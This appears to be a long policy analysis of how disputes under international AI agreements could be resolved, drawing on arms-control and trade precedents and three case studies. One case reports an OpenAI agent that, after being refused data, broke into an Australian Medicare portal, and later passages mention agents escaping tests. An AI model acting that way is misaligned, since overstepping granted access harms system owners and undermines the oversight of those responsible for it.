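The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 between India and Pakistan lists technical questions for a neutral expert to decide and sends legal disputes to a court of arbitration. In 2007 a neutral expert ruled on the design of India's Baglihar dam, accepting some of Pakistan's objections and rejecting others. But when the two countries later disagreed over two more projects, India wanted an expert and Pakistan wanted a court. In 2022 the World Bank, which helps to administer the treaty, let both procedures go ahead. An AI agreement should include a similar list of technical questions and name one person, perhaps the president of the ICJ, to decide quickly which procedure applies.

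### Who decides, and what about a powerful member?

The OPCW's response to Syria shows that a body can act against a member when no member has a veto. After Russia's vetoes in the Security Council ended a joint UN–OPCW investigation in 2017, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the OPCW's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The staff blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to remedy its violations. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights.

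Syria had a powerful ally but was not itself a great power, and the convention has never produced a comparable decision against the United States, China or Russia. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no such right. A government that refused would break the treaty, but nobody could force it to admit the inspectors.

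The book's draft gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council permanent seats but no veto, so a majority could rule against the United States or China. This would be fair to other countries, but it would also make the two leading AI powers reluctant to join. The MIRI agreement's council has only two members, the United States and China. It could rule against any third state, but because the agreement doesn't bar an accused member from voting, either country could block a ruling against itself. The book's draft doesn't bar accused members from voting either, but one vote would matter little in its council of fifteen.

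MIRI defends this by arguing that each of the two powers would rely mainly on its own intelligence agencies and could respond to cheating on its own. This is realistic, but it means the council would only be a place to negotiate the most important disputes, and third states would have no remedy against either power.

One compromise would let the accused state veto penalties but not fact-finding. The United States and China could agree that an inspection goes ahead unless independent experts find the request abusive, while sanctions still need both governments' consent. A great power might accept an inspection it could not stop if it could still block sanctions. The other government would at least get evidence or a public refusal.

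### Stopping a run in time

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can ask a state to correct a problem by a set date. If the state fails, the Conference of all members may suspend that state's rights. In serious cases, the Conference may also recommend collective measures such as sanctions. It cannot expel a state, which is sensible because expulsion would release the violator from its obligations.

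The AI drafts give their councils stronger powers, including the power to order a state to give up AI hardware. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the convention as precedent and says its Executive Council can recommend sanctions, but the convention gives that power to the Conference. The drafts therefore concentrate more authority in a small council than their model does. Neither draft lists deletion of the illegally trained model as a remedy.

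These remedies could easily come too late. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, a typical rate for training, 10,000 H100 chips reach the 10^24 limit in a little under three days, and 100,000 chips reach it in about seven hours. The run would be over before the accused state had to answer the first query. If the limit were a hundred times higher, inspectors would have about a month before a run on 100,000 chips reached it, but the higher limit would also permit much more capable models.

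Stopping a violation that quick would require continuous monitoring and the power to order an immediate pause. Both drafts allow a pause if monitoring of a declared run reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. But under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could lift a pause on its own companies. The book's draft lets the new agency order a pause but doesn't name the official or organ that would do so, and it provides no appeal.

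A better procedure would let the chief inspector order a pause of, say, 72 hours, which the council could extend or end. The developer would lose time on expensive machines, so a fund that all members paid into should compensate it if the suspicion proved wrong. Under a related safeguard in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council considers whether a state that abused its right to request an inspection should bear some of the cost. The AI drafts include nothing similar, though they limit challenge inspections to 20 a year on any one state's territory.

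Both drafts authorise "Protective Actions" as a last resort, ranging from sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Any party with credible evidence could take them, and in an emergency it would not have to wait for a ruling. The council would review the action afterwards. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and it prevails over other treaties. Most states would not accept that a training run counts as an armed attack. These clauses could also undermine the dispute procedure, because a state that expected to lose a vote could strike first and claim an emergency.

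### Where a deadlock goes

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles compliance problems separately from disputes over what the text means or how it applies. In those disputes, the Executive Council may offer to mediate or recommend a time limit for talks, and the two sides may go to the ICJ if both agree. The Council and the Conference can each ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. The Council must take a compliance problem to the General Assembly and the Security Council if it is especially serious and urgent.

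The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a more direct procedure. Its inspectors report non-compliance, and its Board of Governors, which currently has 35 member states and no vetoes, must report any finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. Under the agency's standard inspection agreement, a state can take many disputes to arbitration, but it cannot challenge there a Board finding that the agency is unable to verify the peaceful use of nuclear material. This exception is worth copying because without it, an accused government could continue its programme during years of arbitration.

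North Korea was an early test. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, using American satellite images as evidence. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board declared it non-compliant and referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. The referral came less than a year after the first inspections in May 1992, but the outcome then depended on the Council's permanent members.

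Neither AI draft has a referral clause in its dispute article. The commentary says that the council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated" to the UN, and an appeal to the Security Council is among the steps that should normally precede a Protective Action. Under the MIRI agreement, a proposal without consensus fails, so a suspected violator on the council benefits from a deadlock. The parties could instead agree that, after a set number of days without a decision, the technical findings go to all members and the dispute goes to arbitration.

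The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has proposed a framework convention with an adjudication mechanism. In a framework convention, states agree on general aims first and add detailed rules later. This is a sensible way to begin, but governments should agree on the dispute procedure at the start. The 1992 UN climate convention provided for an annex on arbitration, but its members have never adopted one.

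### Relaxing the limits and leaving the agreement

Members of an AI agreement may also disagree about when it is safe to relax the limits. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for allowing larger training runs. The members would have to approve those conditions, and the organisation would then decide whether they had been met. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

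If they can't agree on an extension either, the limits would presumably lapse at the end of the five-year term, so a government that wanted them to end could refuse every proposal and wait. Under the MIRI agreement, the limits would remain until both powers agreed to change them, which favours the more cautious government. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions if unanimity seems unlikely. That would prevent a single state from blocking them, but everyone would first have to agree on who belonged to the group.

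The withdrawal clauses differ mainly in how long a departing state stays bound. Finke recommends four months' notice, because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time. If a country outside the agreement started to catch up, a member would need to leave quickly enough to respond. The two AI drafts require 12 months' notice and would make the state surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. A government that had decided to race ahead would be unlikely to comply. The MIRI agreement mentions stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These would make withdrawal much harder, but a government might also use them to cripple a rival in an unrelated dispute.

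North Korea also shows how a withdrawal can itself become a dispute. It suspended its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of notice remained. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Finke does not resolve how to handle a contested withdrawal, and neither AI draft provides for a complaint still pending when the accused state withdraws. Under general treaty law, withdrawal does not erase responsibility for earlier breaches, but a claimant would still need a forum. An AI agreement should therefore state that its inspection and dispute procedures continue to apply to anything a member did before its withdrawal took effect, and that no notice of withdrawal can stop an inspection another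 state has already requested.

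## Three disputes taken through the choice of forum

No AI agreement with its own dispute procedure is in force, so a government with a complaint has to use the forums that already exist. Applying the legal adviser's seven questions to three disputes leaves few forums open. The disputes are a real intrusion in Australia, a hypothetical training run and a hypothetical EU restriction on a foreign model.

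### How an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was using an agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, OpenAI later told the agency in charge that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

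| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
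| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses it from New York, where it is still 23 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations and announces an AI safety regulator |

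Some accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), date the intrusion to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face, then took about four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon told the committee that OpenAI's staff had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

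Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The incident was still serious because the agent worked around the portal's restrictions after being denied access to some information.

### What Australia could claim against the United States

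This counts as a deployment dispute even though OpenAI had not released the model. OpenAI was working for itself, so its conduct would not count as that of the United States. Australia would have to argue that the US government breached its own duty of due diligence.

Australia's main obstacle would be proving what the US government knew. OpenAI's security team apparently did not record the intrusion until August, and there is no public sign that anyone in the US government knew of it in June. The attack on Hugging Face, which made the danger widely known, came in July. Australia would therefore have to argue that the government ought to have known, a looser standard that no court has yet applied to AI.

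A complaint about the delay looks more promising. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they can currently decide for themselves whether to report breaches by their agents. Australia could argue that a careful home state would require its developers to warn foreign victims promptly. Australia's own rules require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to The Standard's *Australia steps up response to AI*.

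Even a successful claim would bring little money. Australia could ask for the cost of investigating the breach and securing the portal, but the United States would point out that the portal was outdated and that Australian staff had not noticed the intrusion. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a victim's own negligence can reduce what it receives. The most useful remedy would be an assurance that the United States would prevent a repetition, for example by making developers report incidents.

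Australia would then have to find a forum, and most are closed or unsuitable:

- The International Court of Justice (ICJ) fails on consent, because the United States has no declaration in force under the optional clause. Both countries belong to the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, but it sends disputes to the Court or to arbitration only if both sides agree.
- Arbitration also needs American consent. An agreement like the one in *Trail Smelter* would suit the facts, but neither government has much reason to spend a year or more on an intrusion that did so little damage.
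- Australian courts could hear a case against OpenAI but not one against the United States. State immunity has exceptions for matters such as personal injury and damage to physical property, and unauthorised access to data fits neither.
- World Trade Organization (WTO) panels, and the panels under the two countries' own trade agreement, fail on mandate because no government measure restricted trade. Investment tribunals hear investors' claims, so they are closed too.
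- The Security Council would accept a letter from Australia, but a breach that Australia itself calls minor hardly endangers international peace. The United States could veto any order.
- The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, but the answer would cover the law in general and not the portal.
- The US–China incident channel is open only to those two governments.

### The route Australia took

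Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia expressed its "extreme concern" to Altman and that Albanese was deeply disappointed by the late notice. Australia is not known to have accused the United States of breaking international law, so the two governments had no legal dispute as the ICJ defines one.

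Australia had reasons to keep the US government out of the dispute. The Standard notes that Australia's social media ban for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news had already angered the Trump administration. Australia also wants American companies to train models there, partly because it thinks this would give its authorities more influence over them.

Within days of the disclosure, OpenAI admitted the main facts, acknowledging in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways. A claimant before an international court would have had to prove this. The admission doesn't bind the US government, but Australia could use it as evidence in a later case.

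The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A prosecution would have been difficult anyway, because the main federal offence of accessing restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and apparently nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in.

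One of the 18 recommendations is to consider an offence that would close this gap. A company would commit a crime if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The test is much like due diligence, but it applies directly to the company, so a prosecutor would not have to show what the American government knew. The planned regulator could penalise developers that break security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or report incidents late.

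Australia got these results quickly. It announced the reforms 47 days after disclosing the breach, and OpenAI had changed its practice sooner. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the committee that the company had reported a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

However, the government does not plan to introduce the legislation until 2027, and a new offence would not normally apply to conduct in June 2026. Australian inspectors would also need OpenAI's cooperation to examine a test in California. OpenAI has some reason to cooperate, because in September it had a partnership with a planned Australian data centre that still needed government approval. A smaller country without such projects would have less influence.

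Australia could strengthen its position with little effort by sending Washington a diplomatic note. In it, Australia could describe the intrusion, ask the US government to make sure OpenAI keeps its records, and request prompt warning of any further incident, without accusing the United States of anything. If another American agent later got into an Australian system, the note would help show that the United States knew of the risk, which Australia cannot show for June 2026.

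### A training run that has harmed nobody

Suppose a government's intelligence service reports that a company in a rival state will soon begin a three-month training run. The company's engineers doubt they could control the resulting system. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and the rival state says the company is careful.

The most defensible claim is that the rival failed to have the cross-border risk assessed before the training run began, as in the case over Costa Rica's road along the San Juan River. The claimant would still have to show that it was itself entitled to complain about a danger that affects everyone.

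If the rival is the United States or China, a court claim fails for lack of consent. If it is the United Kingdom, the claimant must give six months' notice, which is twice as long as the training run would last. The Netherlands is a more realistic respondent, at least if the claimant has itself accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction.

A claimant that got that far would ask for provisional measures, and would do better to ask for information than for a halt. In November 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. The judges refused because they did not think the situation was urgent enough. But within 24 days of Ireland's request, they ordered the two governments to exchange information about the plant's risks and to work out measures to prevent pollution.

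The same tribunal went further in 2003, when Malaysia complained about Singapore's land reclamation. It told the two states to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects, and they settled the dispute in 2005. A similar order would suit a dispute over a training run, since each side could appoint specialists to examine the developer's safety tests. But both cases relied on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and no treaty gives a court similar powers over data centres.

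Evidence would be a problem in any court. The claimant's best information would probably come from spies or intercepted messages, and disclosing it could expose the source. If the claimant withheld it, the judges might see only satellite images of a large building and the rival's assurance that everything was under control.

An advisory opinion does not require the rival's consent or secret evidence. The training run would be over long before the Court gave its opinion, but the opinion would apply to later runs, including the claimant's own. A government with a frontier programme should therefore check that it could meet the standard it wants the Court to declare.

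The Security Council could meet within a day, but it could order a halt only if no permanent member vetoed it. The claimant would also be making a public accusation based on secret evidence. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the Council with intelligence about Iraqi weapons programmes. Several members were unconvinced, and much of the intelligence turned out to be wrong. A government that made a similar mistake about a training run would have trouble getting others to take its next warning seriously.

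A direct channel is the best way to affect a training run that is about to start. The claimant can share sensitive evidence privately, and the rival can change its plans without appearing to give in. The United States and China agreed on a channel in September 2026, but it is meant for incidents. A planned run is not an incident, so it would fit better in their AI dialogue or in a call between senior officials.

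The request should be specific. The claimant could ask these questions:

- How large is the run, and when will it end?
- What tests will the developer carry out during training, and will it share the results?
- Can the model reach outside networks while it is being trained or tested?
- Which results would make the developer stop?

The rival is more likely to answer if it gets the same information about the claimant's runs. It could still lie, and the claimant could check the answers only against its own intelligence. But a false answer given directly to another government would at least hurt the rival diplomatically if it were discovered.

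A message also has to reach someone who can act on it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. Similarly, in the Medicare incident, OpenAI's email took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. A warning about a training run should go to named officials on both sides who are on duty at all hours.

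Most states have no AI channel to either power, so they would have to rely on ordinary diplomacy, ideally backed by a country that supplies the rival with chips or chip-making machines. They can work on a General Assembly request at the same time, as long as the question names no state. Naming the rival would give it a reason to break off the private talks.

### The EU restricts a foreign model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

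The Commission normally proceeds in stages. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Article 93 then lets it ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

The Commission used these powers within a month. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some concerning safety and security and others addressed to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that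 the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their agents. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that their replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. In early December the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company or restricted any of their models.

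The case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as open. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as he says happened with Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

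The Commission has a reasonable argument, because Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess dangers from development as well as from use. The companies can reply that this duty begins only once a model is on the market. The Commission would have a stronger argument if the escaped model was a version of one the company already sold in the EU.

Suppose that in 2027 the Commission evaluates an American model sold in the EU, concludes that agents built on it keep breaking into other companies' networks, and restricts the model throughout the EU. The US government calls the restriction protectionist.

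The United States cannot sue the EU at the ICJ, because only states can appear before it and the EU is not a state. The United States could try to sue a member state, such as Germany, under one of its old commercial treaties, but the Commission, not the member state, would have made the decision. The Security Council has no role in a dispute over market access. An investment claim would probably fail too, because selling access to a chatbot from servers in California is unlikely to count as an investment in Europe. That leaves the WTO, the EU's own courts and negotiation.

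### The WTO, the EU courts or talks

At the WTO, the United States could argue that the EU treated an American service worse than European ones. If a European model with the same flaw had stayed on sale, the EU's safety defence would be as weak as the American one in *US – Gambling*. But if the EU also relied on security, the United States would have difficulty objecting, because it holds that panels may not review such claims.

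Even if the United States won, the EU could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. If the restricted model were Chinese, China would be better placed, because it and the EU both belong to the interim appeal arrangement. However, their patent dispute suggests that a final ruling could take more than three years.

The EU's General Court in Luxembourg can annul a Commission decision, which a WTO panel cannot do. Only EU judges can settle what the AI Act covers. The developer would normally have to bring the case itself, within about two months.

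The home state would play a small part at most. In 2021 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, allowed Venezuela to challenge EU sanctions because they affected it directly. A restriction on a company's model, however, would affect mainly the company. In 2018 the court refused to let the United States join Apple's case against an order to pay €13 billion in back taxes. Trade law would not help the developer either, since EU courts generally don't review EU measures against WTO rules.

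How quickly a court rules depends on the procedure. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, challenged a Commission decision under the EU's digital competition law in November 2023. The General Court fast-tracked the case and ruled against the company eight months later. Microsoft, by contrast, waited more than three years for its 2007 judgment on a Commission competition decision.

A developer can ask for a restriction to be suspended during the case, but it must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and lost sales rarely count. In September 2023 Amazon persuaded a judge to suspend part of its duty to publish a register of its advertisements. The Court of Justice reversed the suspension six months later because it gave more weight to the public interest in the EU's rules for large platforms. A safety restriction on a frontier model would involve the same kind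 of public interest.

Negotiation can happen at two levels. Under the AI Act, the Commission may first discuss its concerns with the developer and make the developer's promises legally binding. These talks concern what is wrong with the model, so they may solve the actual problem. In one encouraging example, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

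Talks between governments are more likely to turn into a quarrel about trade. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google almost €3 billion, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. Bloomberg expects the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase such tensions. If the EU lifted a restriction on a model because of tariffs, the model would be as dangerous as before.

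Governments also can't override EU law by negotiating. In October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the arrangement under which companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States. The EU and the United States adopted a replacement nine months later, which the Court also struck down in 2020. The home state could contribute more by offering the Commission its own test results, or by helping the developer show that a fix works.

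### How the routes compare with the pace of AI

A common measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete, given as the time a skilled person would need. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double seven times, a 128-fold increase, in the roughly 28 months the climate opinion took.

| Route | Example | Time taken | Growth in task length at this rate |
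|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | Falkland Islands, 1982 | 1 day | Almost none |
| ICJ provisional measures | Ukraine against Russia, 2022 | 18 days | 1.1 times |
| Talks between regulator and developer | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 weeks | 1.2 times |
| National reform plan | Australia, from OpenAI's email to the announcement | 2 months | 1.4 times |
| EU General Court, fast track | ByteDance, 2023–24 | 8 months | 4 times |
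| Urgent advisory opinion | Israel's obligations to the UN, 2024–25 | 10 months | Almost 6 times |
| Arbitration | Abyei, 2008–09 | About 1 year | 8 times |
| ICJ judgment | *Nicaragua*, 1984–86 | Almost 27 months | About 100 times |
| Advisory opinion | Climate change, 2023–25 | 28 months | 128 times |
| WTO panel and appeal award | EU against China on patents, 2022–25 | 41 months | About 1,200 times |

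The last column extrapolates a trend and is not a forecast. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that level. From a starting point of 16 hours, a 128-fold increase would mean tasks of about 2,000 hours, which is roughly a year of full-time work and far longer than anything yet measured.

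The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019. Over 28 months, the time horizon would grow more than 700-fold at the first rate and about 20-fold at the second. A model that can do longer tasks also isn't necessarily proportionally more dangerous.

Even at the slowest of these rates, a judgment about a particular model would arrive after developers had moved on to much more capable ones. A judgment about a general duty would stay useful for longer. If the ICJ held that states must have the risks of a large training run assessed before it starts, the rule would apply to models that did not exist when the case began. Claimants should therefore take questions about general rules to slow forums, and disputes over individual models, agents and training runs to fast ones.

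In the table below, "best route" means the one most likely to achieve something useful under present law.

| Dispute | Best available route | Mistake most likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An American agent gets into an Australian government portal | Australian regulation of the developer, with a diplomatic note to Washington to put it on notice | Limiting the new law to released models, when the agent was under internal test |
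| A rival's training run may produce an uncontrollable system | Direct talks between senior officials about this run; for states without such access, diplomacy through chip suppliers and a General Assembly request for an advisory opinion on future runs | Sending a general warning that the rival can answer with a general reassurance |
| The EU restricts a foreign model and the home state objects | Talks between the developer and the Commission about fixing the model, with a case before the General Court in reserve | Letting the two-month deadline for going to court pass while the talks continue |
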